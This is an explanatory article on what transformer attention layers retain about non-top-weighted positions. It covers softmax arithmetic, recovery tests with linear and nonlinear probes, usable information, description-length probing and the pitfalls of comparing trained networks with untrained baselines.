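# What trained attention layers retain about positions other than the top-weighted one

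## What does an attention layer pass on from each position?

Attention moves information between positions in the input of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation. For each position, an attention layer computes weighted averages of vectors from many positions and adds the results to the vector already at that position. Averaging loses information, because different sets of numbers can have the same average. How much an attention layer loses depends mostly on how unequal the weights are and what values the vectors can take.

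### From token states to a weighted average

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words, and in many small experiments they are short lists of numbers. Each token occupies a position, and for each position the network holds a vector, called the token state, which every layer updates. At the start, the state encodes only the token and, usually, its position. In the original transformer, each state has 512 coordinates.

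An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token state x by three matrices, Q, K and V, and so obtains three shorter vectors per position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at position t and the key at position s settle how much position s will count in the update of position t. The value is what position s supplies. For one head the computation runs:

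score(t, s) = q(t) · k(s)

weight(t, s) = exp(β · score(t, s)) / Σᵣ exp(β · score(t, r))

output(t) = O · Σₛ weight(t, s) · v(s)

The score is a dot product, a raw measure of how well two positions match. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The sum over r covers every position t can attend to. In a language model, these are t itself and the positions before it, because the network masks the later ones. The matrix O maps the weighted average back to the size of a token state.

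The scaling factor β controls how strongly softmax favours higher scores. Vaswani and colleagues set it to 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key (64 in their model, so β was 1/8). If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and without scaling, large products would push softmax into a region where its gradients are very small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, presents the same formula as canonical, alongside newer variants such as grouped-query attention.

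### Three positions and one number

Suppose a head attends to three positions, A, B and C, with scores of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, and let β be 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.12 and 1.05, which sum to 10.56, so the weights are about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. For simplicity, let each value be a single number and leave out the matrix O. If the values are 10, 20 and 50, the output is 7 + 4 + 5 = 16. If they are 10, 30 and 30, the output is also 16, from 7 + 6 + 3.

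These two cases can't be distinguished from the output alone, and infinitely many others give the same output, because for any values at B and C, some value at A brings the total to 16. So the output does not determine even the value at A, the position with 70% of the weight.

Real values are vectors, but that does not by itself make them recoverable from the head's output, because the head applies the same three weights to every coordinate and so reduces 192 numbers to 64. The weights need not change when the tokens do, even though keys and values come from the same states. K maps 512 coordinates to 64, so a state can change along at least 448 independent directions without changing its key, and those changes may well alter the value that V produces.

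The argument assumes that values can be any real number. If each value could only be 0 or 1, the eight combinations would give eight different outputs (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1), so you could recover all three values from a single number. This matters for language models because their vocabularies are finite.

Now multiply the scores by 5, which has the same effect as setting β to 5. The weights become roughly 0.998, 0.002 and 0.00006.

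| Values at A, B, C | Output with the original scores | Output with the scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 50 | 16 | 10.02 |
| 10, 30, 30 | 16 | 10.04 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 16.00 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 16 | 19.98 |

In these cases the sharpened output matches A's value to within a few hundredths but barely responds to B and C. Raising B from 20 to 30 moves the output by about 0.02. With the original weights, the same change moved the output by 2, but the output didn't give any position's value precisely, including A's.

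The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scaled scores, so the weights depend only on score differences. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a paper on how attention specialises during language-model pretraining, uses this to derive the score range that sharp attention needs. If one of N positions gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, the other N − 1 share at most ε, so at least one of them gets no more than ε/(N − 1). The gap between the highest and lowest scaled scores must then be at least log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For a 99% share, this minimum is 5.3 with three positions, 8.7 with 64 and 11.5 with 1,024. The gap in the example is 1.95 before the multiplication and 9.75 after it. A network can also widen the gap without changing β, through larger entries in Q and K.

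For a given head and query, the top-weighted position is the one with the largest weight, here A. The second-ranked position is the one with the next largest, here B. Every position except the top-weighted one is non-maximal, here B and C. Multiplying the scores by a positive number changes the weights but not the ranking.

Each head has its own ranking of positions, so a layer with eight heads can have up to eight different top-weighted positions for the same query. Positions can also tie. In *InfoFlow*, a theoretical and experimental study of what multi-layer transformers can retrieve, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-head network to output the sum of the first three tokens in a sequence of ten. The head learned to give each of those three positions a weight of 1/3 and the rest a weight of 0, whatever the tokens were, so it had no single top-weighted position. A position's contribution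 to the output depends on its value as well as its weight. With values of 10, 20 and 50 and the original scores, C contributes more than B does.

### What the residual connection keeps

The weighted averages are only part of what position t carries forward. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the state that was there before:

x′(t) = x(t) + output₁(t) + output₂(t) + …

This addition is the residual connection. The first term has no attention weight, so a position's own state enters the sum in full even if every head gives that position a weight near zero. Yu and colleagues therefore treat a position's own token as accessible after attention "by construction".

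That description of the architecture is right, but x(t) can be separated from the sum only because states have many dimensions. If they were single numbers, x(t) would be as hard to pick out of the total as A's value was to pick out of 16. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running total as a communication channel between layers. Each head writes to a comparatively small subspace, different heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap, and information persists until some layer deletes it. The paper also reports hints of such deletion, as some heads and neurons seem to read information and write out its negative. A position's own token therefore survives by default, whatever the attention weights are, but a trained network could still erase it.

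The residual connection at t adds nothing about other positions. In the first layer, t's state can get information about B only through an attention head, because the feed-forward block works on each position separately. If a head leaves B out of t's state, B's own state still carries B's token and a later layer can fetch it from there, so the loss is much smaller than if the whole network had dropped B.

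### Before and after training

A randomly initialised transformer has its full architecture, but its matrices hold random, normally small numbers. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on examples.

Attention in an untrained network usually spreads almost evenly. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a small initialisation scale, which makes the query-key products centre on zero and hardly vary, so softmax gives each of T positions a weight of about 1/T. Larger random matrices would produce sharper attention at the start. In the example, each position gets a third, and values of 10, 20 and 50 give an output of 26.7. With a thousand positions, each contributes only about a thousandth of its value to the output, so an even spread does not make every position easy to read.

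Even an untrained network favours some next tokens over others. When Li and colleagues fed random sequences to a randomly initialised network, the token it predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as it would under random sampling. The feed-forward blocks caused this preference. A version with only attention did not show it, but adding attention to the feed-forward blocks made it stronger.

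Training often concentrates the attention weights. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy task in which the answer depends on a single token out of T. At first that token gets a weight of 1/T, and the attention scores receive no useful training signal until the matrix that turns the token into an answer has improved. After that, improvements in attention and in the matrix speed each other up, and the error falls abruptly after a long plateau.

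*S³* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, measures attention entropy in Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. Attention entropy is highest when all weights are equal and zero when one position has all the weight. For three positions, an even split has an entropy of 1.10, the weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 have 0.80, and the sharpened weights have about 0.015. Across saved training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, the entire fall in entropy took place within roughly the first 2% of steps. The test covered one model and ten passages of 1,024 tokens, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models.

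How concentrated attention becomes also depends on the task. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained a transformer on transitive inference (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C) and found nearly uniform attention weights at the end of training, as its analysis of the task had predicted. The three equal weights in *InfoFlow* are another example of attention that isn't concentrated on one position. Because training doesn't always make attention sharp, the sharpness of a given head needs to be measured.

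### Present, usable, used

The claim that a token state "retains" something about a position can mean three things, which are easily confused.

Information is present in a state if the state determines it, so that two inputs that differ in that information never lead to the same state. In the example with real-valued numbers, B's value is not present in the output, although the output may still make some values more likely than others. If the values are restricted to 0 and 1, B's value is present, and it remains present under sharpening because the eight outputs move closer together but stay distinct. A standard measure of partial presence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A probe is a decoder fitted to read a property out of a network's states, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily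 powerful probe would measure exactly the mutual information.

Actual decoders have limits, and usable information is what a decoder with stated limits can extract. With 0-or-1 values and sharpened weights, a reader who rounds the output to two decimal places recovers A but learns nothing about B or C, though all three are present. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information formally by how well the best function in an allowed family can predict. The measure reduces to mutual information if the family is unrestricted. Under a restriction, computation can create usable information, even though it can't create information in the ordinary sense. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing to what the ciphertext and key already determine, but it gives a lot of usable information to a reader who could not have broken the cipher.

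*Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if decoders can be any function, two representations that are one-to-one recodings of each other are equally useful. A comparison of two networks that claims training made some token "more recoverable" therefore needs to specify the class of decoders, usually linear maps.

A network uses information if its output depends on that information. A decoder, or probe, cannot establish this, however well it performs, because it is not part of the network. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this disconnect among the main limitations of probing. Establishing use requires an intervention on the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's states and checked whether its word predictions got worse, as they should if the model relies on those properties. The paper found that a probe's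 success at reading a property did not guarantee that the model used it for prediction.

A linear decoder can also miss information that affects a transformer's output, because the transformer's later layers are not linear. Failure to decode information linearly therefore does not show that the output is independent of it.

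## How is retained information measured?

A recovery test measures how accurately a decoder can reconstruct a chosen input token from a recorded token state. If the decoder is accurate on new inputs, the state retains the token in a form that this decoder can read. The score also depends on the type of decoder and the error formula, so a low error doesn't always mean attention passed the token on, and a high error doesn't always mean the token is gone.

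### The recovery test

Yu and colleagues ran recovery tests on small two-layer transformers that process 64 tokens at a time, each token being a short list of numbers. For one attention head, a full version of the test goes as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that fitting a decoder cannot change the states.
2. Run many input sequences through the network and record x′(t), the state at each position t just after the attention layer has added its output.
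3. For every t, rank the positions by the head's attention scores and note the position s(t) that has the chosen rank, such as first or second.
4. Pair each state x′(t) with the original token x(s(t)).
5. Fit a decoder g that maps the states to the tokens.
6. Score g on pairs from sequences that played no part in the fitting.

In step 5, Yu and colleagues fit a separate linear regression for each head. One of their networks has six heads in the first layer and states of 36 coordinates, so they fit six decoders for it, each of which maps 36 numbers to a token. Testing the second-ranked position instead of the top-weighted one changes only step 3. The ranking always comes from the network under test, so a trained and an untrained network usually have different target tokens for the same input.

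Yu and colleagues don't mention a held-out set for the decoder. This probably matters little for a linear map of that size, because each output coordinate has only about 36 coefficients and even a thousand sequences would supply 64,000 pairs. A large nonlinear decoder could memorise its training pairs, so step 6 is essential for that kind of decoder.

The recorded state x′(t) contains the output of every head in the layer. If one head's second-ranked position is another head's top-weighted position, the decoder may recover the token through the other head. The test therefore measures what the state retains. Measuring what a single head passed on would require fitting the decoder to that head's output alone.

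### What the error means

The normalised recovery error for head i is

Eᵢ = average of |gᵢ(x′(t)) − x(sᵢ(t))|² / |x(sᵢ(t))|²

where the bars denote the length of a vector and the average runs over input sequences and positions. An error of 0 means perfect recovery. An error of 0.04 means that the decoder typically misses by about a fifth of the token's length.

A decoder that always outputs the zero vector scores exactly 1, because the numerator then equals the denominator. Other constant guesses can do better or worse. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, 1 or 3 with equal probability. Always guessing 1.2 gives (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.2 without any information from the state. If the tokens are 1 and −3, always guessing their average, −1, gives (4 + 0.44)/2 = 2.2. In general, the best constant guess has an error of

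1 − |average of x/|x|²|² / average of 1/|x|²

which is below 1 unless x/|x|² averages to zero.

The tokens an attention head selects tend to resemble each other, so a decoder can achieve a low error by making the same guess every time. One of the experiments by Yu and colleagues uses 64 tokens, each with four independent standard normal coordinates. Over all tokens, no constant guess has an error below 1. But if a head always prefers the token with the largest first coordinate, that coordinate averages about 2.3, and a decoder that always outputs (2.3, 0, 0, 0) has an error of about 0.35. For the second-ranked token, the best constant guess has an error of about 0.4. An error well below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the state retains anything about the selected token.

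The same paper also reports NMSE, which measures how well its networks perform their tasks. The best constant guess does score 1 on NMSE. Numbers on the two scales are not comparable.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* makes the dependence on the decoder explicit. Let X be the state, Y the token to recover and V the family of allowed decoders. Each decoder outputs a probability distribution over possible values of Y. H(Y | X) under V is the lowest average surprise, or negative log probability, that any decoder in V can reach when it receives X. H(Y) under V is the same quantity when the decoder receives nothing. The usable information is the difference:

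I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the difference equals R² times the total variance of Y, where R² is the share of variance that linear regression explains. A linear recovery test therefore estimates usable information for a linear reader, though normalised differently.

The earlier example with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 shows how much the measurement depends on V. If the values at A, B and C are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output still contains all three. A linear decoder explains a share of the variance in each position's value equal to that position's squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

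| Position | R² with the original scores | R² with the scores × 5 | Thresholds needed for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.999996 | 1 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.000004 | 3 |
| C | 0.02 | below 0.00000001 | 7 |

A decoder with thresholds can recover A, B and C from the output. A is 1 if the output is above 0.5. B is 1 if the output is between 0.15 and 0.5 or above 0.85, which takes three thresholds, and C takes seven. Expanding V from linear maps to small networks with three threshold units therefore raises the explained variance of B from 7% to 100%, although the state hasn't changed. Multiplying the scores by 5 doesn't change the number of thresholds, but it shrinks the smallest gap between outputs from 0.1 to about 0.00006, so a little noise would make C unreadable.

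*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites a proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states in a language model. The last token's state therefore almost surely contains the whole prompt, so asking what it retains reveals little unless the decoder is limited. Parts of the prompt differ in how hard they are to read from that state.

Usable information also has a conditional form, which helps with a weakness of the recovery test. The query at t comes from x(t), so x(t) may already indicate what kind of token the head tends to attend to there. Because the residual connection keeps x(t) in the state, a decoder can use this even if the attention output contributes nothing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on floors and ceilings for probe scores, describes how to correct for this by fitting one decoder to a baseline and another to the baseline together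 with the state of interest, then counting only the improvement. In the recovery test, the natural baseline would be x(t), and the measure would be H_V(Y | x(t)) − H_V(Y | x(t), x′(t)).

### Linear and nonlinear decoders

The case for linear decoders is that the parts of a transformer that read a state, such as the next layer's query, key and value matrices, start by applying a linear map, usually after a normalisation step. A linear decoder therefore shows roughly what one such map could extract.

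Sometimes a decoder has the same form as the model's own final step. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) studied forecasting models that end in a linear projection. For properties of the input such as volatility, small nonlinear decoders already reached their ceiling on the embeddings, before any transformer layer. Linear decoders started at about 30 to 42% accuracy, where chance is 25%, and gained between 2.9 and 34.5 percentage points at the feed-forward block. The block had converted the information into a form that the forecasting step can read, which the nonlinear decoders alone would not have shown.

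The match is looser in the networks that Yu and colleagues tested. There, the state x′(t) goes into a feed-forward block with 384 hidden units, which could in principle apply thresholds like those in the example. The block might therefore be able to recover the second-ranked token even when a linear map can't. A two-layer decoder with 384 hidden units would better estimate what the network could use.

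Linear decoders can also find information before the network uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia language models through training and found that a probe could read the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from the models' states before their output layers expressed it. Replacing the output layer of Pythia-1B at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered its prediction loss by 1.50 nats, so the early states held information that the early output layer couldn't yet use.

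Results from 2026 vary on how much nonlinear decoders add. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state, found the answer in 61 of them. A version of the lens with adjustable scale and offset found it in one more, and a two-layer network found it in another five. In one of those five, the network had the right answer among its top ten guesses 91% of the time, against 8% for the logit lens and 35% for the same network fitted to shuffled labels. But neither lens is a freely fitted linear map, so part of the network's advantage may come from linearly decodable information in directions the output matrix ignores. In the remaining five combinations, no decoder found the answer, even though adding a task vector to the states steered the model to it.

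Nonlinear decoders made less difference in two other studies. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in the end-of-text state of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. A nonlinear decoder raised the score from 0.045 to 0.214 at layer 2, but at every layer it scored below the 0.359 of a linear decoder that saw only which words were in the text. This supports the paper's view that the state had lost the relation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear decoders raised accuracy but led to the same conclusions as linear ones.

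The more powerful the decoder, the harder it is to tell whether its success comes from the state or from the decoder itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that when the probe is an arbitrary universal approximator, a positive result may come from the probe's own power. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested a related method, which maps a network's states to the steps of an algorithm, and found that with sufficiently complex maps, almost any network matched the algorithm, including networks that couldn't do the task. Linear maps have a milder version of the problem. In an example from *Parasite Features* (2026), a linear map relies on a neuron that has no causal role in the model.

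### Classifying the token

In a language model, each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so the decoder can be a classifier that outputs a probability for every entry instead of a vector. This can reveal partial information that regression misses. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,768 equally likely tokens, so that specifying one takes 15 bits, and a state narrows the second-ranked token down to two equally likely candidates. Only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the state retains 14 bits. The classifier's accuracy is 50%, and its cross-entropy, the average surprise at the true token, is 1 bit. A regression decoder would do best by predicting the midpoint of the two candidates' vectors. If those vectors have equal length and point in opposite directions, the midpoint is zero and the normalised error is 1, the same as for a decoder that ignores the state.

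Accuracy alone would miss most of the retained information, so cross-entropy is worth reporting too. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it for linear classifiers that predict each position's own token. The token is easy to predict in the earliest layers and hardest to predict around the middle of the network. It then becomes partly predictable again before a final decline.

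When a model's vocabulary is large, the data used to fit a classifier may omit most of it. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a language model that compresses the vectors from which attention computes its keys and values. A linear classifier with 32,768 classes identified the token with 97% accuracy from the full vectors and 73% from the compressed ones. The classifier was fitted on 80% of 12,800 positions, so more than two-thirds of the vocabulary can't have appeared in the fitting data. The scores therefore describe tokens common enough to appear in a hundred passages.

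*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear classifiers on states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify tokens at nearby positions, from three places back to one place ahead. At the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", the state had lost much of the information the classifiers could read about that token and the preceding ones. Other tokens showed no such effect. The test selects positions by distance rather than attention rank, so it can't show whether the lost tokens had high or low weights.

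### Counting the cost of decoding

A decoder's final accuracy doesn't measure how hard that accuracy was to reach. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. Using a decoder can shorten the message, but the total also includes the bits needed to communicate the decoder.

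In the online version, sender and receiver agree on a decoder's architecture and training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without compression. Both sides train the decoder on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

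where pᵢ is the decoder trained on the first i blocks. A decoder that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code. The alternative, a variational code, charges for the decoder's weights directly.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. On ELMo's context-free embeddings, a decoder predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and random tags, assigned to each word as a control, with 96.3%. The embeddings seemed to encode the random tags better by accuracy, but the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Code length also separated ELMo's trained first layer from a randomly initialized one more clearly than accuracy did. The trained layer had 97.8% accuracy and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the random one. Description-length probes remain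 in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

In the three-position example, a good enough decoder recovers A, B and C perfectly, so its accuracy is the same for all three. The code for B would be longer than the code for A, because a rule with three thresholds takes more examples to learn than a rule with one. The code for C would be longer still. Linear regression gives B a score near zero, which could mean either that B is gone or that it is present but hard to decode, and description length can distinguish the two. Voita and Titov's version of the method needs a finite set of labels, so real-valued tokens would first have to go into bins.

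### Sampling inputs that share a state

All these measures require the researcher to choose a target in advance. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead examine the set of all inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of a given activation z, which they call its ε-preimage. The activation encodes what these inputs have in common and has lost what varies among them.

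There are too many possible inputs to list, so Huang and colleagues train a second transformer to generate inputs from an activation z. They add noise and sample at a high temperature to get varied candidates, then run each candidate through the original network and exclude it if its activation is too far from z. The generator could still miss whole groups of matching inputs, which would make the activation look more informative than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this by enumerating inputs in one task and constructing counterexamples in others.

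One network counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. In its second layer, the position that produces the answer attends almost entirely to the position of that letter. The samples show that this transfer keeps the count but largely loses the letter's identity, since strings about "c" or "m" give nearly the same state as strings about "g" when the count is the same. So a position can receive almost all the attention while little of its own token is retained. A test that tries only to recover the letter would fail and would not detect the count.

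Another network adds three-digit numbers, and some of its heads read two digits at once. Some activations retain both digits separately. Others retain only their sum, so the samples include pairs such as 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 1 and 8. Huang and colleagues found this sum-only encoding only where the digits add up to 9, a special case because a carry can then pass through to the next place. A regression on either digit would score poorly and would not show that the activation retains the sum. When a head averages several positions, its output may well retain their combination without retaining the individual tokens.

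The threshold ε sets how large an effect must be to count. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1 of the activation's length in their counting and addition tasks. In the three-position example with sharpened weights and A at 1, changing B from 0 to 1 moves the output by about 0.002. Both inputs therefore fall in the same preimage, and B counts as absent even though it still slightly affects the output.

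The method agreed with earlier, more laborious analyses on 23 of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The largest model in the study was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The method needs a trained generator and a person to inspect the samples, so applying it to every head of a current model would take a lot of work.

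## Why compare a trained network with an untrained one?

In the six-head network that Yu and colleagues trained, a linear decoder reconstructed the first head's second-ranked token with a normalised error of 0.41. A decoder that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. The error for the same head was also 0.41 before training, when all the weights were random, so the trained network's error alone is no evidence that it learned to retain that token.

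The second measurement is the untrained baseline, which keeps the architecture, the data and the type of decoder but replaces the learned weights with random ones. It estimates the score the decoder would get if the network had learned nothing, and that score is often surprisingly good.

### What random weights preserve

A decoder can usually recover a token after random weights have scrambled it. The tokens in this experiment have 4 coordinates and the states have 36, so a random linear map from tokens to states almost surely gives different tokens different states, and another linear map can recover each token exactly. A linear map to fewer coordinates loses information, but by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection can still roughly preserve the distances among n points with a number of coordinates that grows only with log n.

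A random nonlinear layer can make information easier to decode linearly. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) builds on Cover's 1965 observation that a nonlinear map into a high-dimensional space makes classes more likely to be linearly separable, provided the points don't fill the space densely.

Random layers also preserve sparse structure. Suppose a state is a sum of a few active features out of many, x = Dz + noise. Most entries of z are zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, so the same few features are active in new directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, offer this as one reason random transformers can look interpretable. They also passed toy data through a random two-layer network and found signs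 that the network adds sparse structure, even to structureless Gaussian inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

The residual connection carries a position's own token forward in full, but random attention preserves much less of the other tokens. With near-even weights over 64 independent tokens, a linear decoder can explain only 1/64, or 1.6%, of the variance of the token at any position fixed in advance, so the error would be close to 1. In the untrained six-head network, however, the errors for the top-weighted token range from 0.32 to 0.49.

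The way a head selects its target probably explains most of the gap. The score of position s for the query at t is

score(t, s) = (Q x(t)) · (K x(s)) = (KᵀQ x(t)) · x(s)

so the top-weighted token tends to point in the direction KᵀQ x(t). A linear decoder can multiply the x(t) in the state by a suitably scaled KᵀQ and so get a fair guess at the selected token. The second-ranked token leans in the same direction almost as strongly, so the guess works for it too. None of this requires training.

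### Untrained encoders before transformers

Untrained baselines performed well in work on recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a running state. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained recurrent encoders on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, generating the neighbouring sentences (skip-thought) and reproducing the input. As a baseline, they used an untrained encoder with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. They froze every encoder and fitted classifiers with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's part of speech from the encoder's state at that word.

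These are the accuracies for the first recurrent layer. The second column is for a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, and the last column is for a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Share of labelled data for the classifier | Most frequent tag | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
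| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

The trained encoder beat the untrained one by about three percentage points with all the labels, and by twenty with 1% of them. With 1%, the untrained encoder also did worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random states let a classifier identify the neighbouring words, and that with enough labels it could memorise which word patterns go with which tags.

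To check this, they tested how well classifiers could identify the word a fixed number of places away, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Classifiers did better with the untrained encoders than with any trained one. So training had improved the grammatical information in the states while making the identity of nearby words harder to read. After skip-thought training with attention on 1 million sentences, though, classifiers using the second layer reached only 44.3% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with about 90% for an untrained second layer.

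A recurrent network doesn't average its inputs the way an attention head does, so these numbers don't apply to attention. But they show that an untrained network can retain information about its inputs, so a trained-to-untrained error ratio above 1 is unsurprising.

Wieting and Kiela asked how much training adds to sentence encoders. They kept pre-trained word vectors and combined them using a random projection followed by pooling, a random recurrent network, or an echo state network (a recurrent network with random weights scaled so that old inputs fade). They trained only a logistic regression on top of these encoders. Across ten standard tasks, with five random seeds, the best random encoder trailed InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, by 1.7 points on average. It beat SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, by 0.4 points. Wieting and Kiela acknowledge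 that the comparison with SkipThought is not quite fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

The random encoders did well partly because of their size. Pooling the original 300-coordinate word vectors gave 81.5% on classifying questions by type, while randomly projecting them to 4,096 coordinates before pooling gave 88.8%. A wider state gives the classifier more coefficients to fit, whatever the state contains, so the baseline needs to be as wide as the network under test. A randomly initialised copy of the same architecture automatically has the same width.

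### Random transformers and dead salmon

Also in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the same check to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most for a prediction. According to the summary in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they found that the maps could still look plausible after the model's weights were randomised. If a map stays plausible under random weights, its plausibility is not evidence about what the model learned.

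Heap and colleagues ran the check on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a state down into interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with a hidden layer much wider than the state (64 times wider here). It learns to reconstruct each state with only a few hidden units active (32 here). Researchers then have a language model write an explanation of a unit based on the text that activates it. They score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to identify which tokens activate the unit.

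The study fitted these autoencoders to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with every weight matrix redrawn at random to match the original's mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

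In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. The trained and random versions' scores differed more in the smallest models.

The features did differ. Units in the random versions usually responded to one token or a handful, while units in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract features. The residual connection should produce single-token features in a random transformer, since it carries each position's own token through every layer. The noise version supports this reading, because a token there has no consistent vector to carry. The explanation scores therefore measured a real property of random networks that doesn't depend on training.

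*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper proposes a statistical test for the equivalent problem in AI. Apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with fresh random weights, and compute

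p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from its 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

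By this standard, the comparison by Yu and colleagues is weak. They report one untrained network for each trained one, and a single random copy can't give a p-value below 0.5. But the heads within a layer start from separate random weights, so their scores give some idea of how much the baseline varies.

### Different networks, different targets

In most probing experiments, the target is the same for both networks because it doesn't depend on their weights, as when the probe tests whether a word is a noun. In a recovery test, the target depends on each network's own ranking. If the rankings before and after training are unrelated, a head's top-weighted position out of 64 will be the same in both networks for only about one query in 64. The trained-to-untrained ratio then compares errors on two almost entirely different sets of tokens.

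This matters because some sets of tokens are easier to guess than others. If an untrained head picks tokens regardless of their content, the best constant guess has an error of 1. If training made that head always pick the token with the largest first coordinate, as in the earlier example, the error would fall to about 0.35, even if neither state contained anything from the selected position.

The bias can also make the gain from training look too small. A trained head might pass on more information about its target but have targets that are harder to guess. These two changes could cancel, leaving the ratio near 1 despite a real gain.

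One remedy is to use the trained network's rankings to choose the target tokens, then test how well decoders recover those same tokens from each network's states. The untrained network's attention didn't favour these tokens, so its score would show what a random network keeps about them anyway. Using the untrained network's rankings instead would show whether training makes the tokens that the head originally favoured harder to recover. Yu and colleagues report neither comparison.

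### Starting weights and seeds

The baseline also depends on the initial random weights. In the six-head network, the untrained errors for the second-ranked token run from 0.38 to 0.53, while the trained errors all lie between 0.41 and 0.42. Almost all of the variation in the ratios therefore comes from the untrained network. Head 5 has a ratio of 0.78, an apparent gain of 22%, because its untrained error was unusually high; its trained error is the same as the other heads'. It also had the highest untrained error for the top-weighted token, at 0.49, so its initial weights probably selected tokens that were hard to guess. Head 3 has a ratio of 1.09 because its untrained error was unusually low.

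Yu and colleagues kept the best of their random seeds for each configuration. With five heads in each layer, that was seed 9 in the test on the top-weighted token and seed 0 in the test on the second-ranked one. The two results come from different networks, so they can't show what a single network keeps about both tokens. Averaging over many seeds would fix this and give the baseline an error bar.

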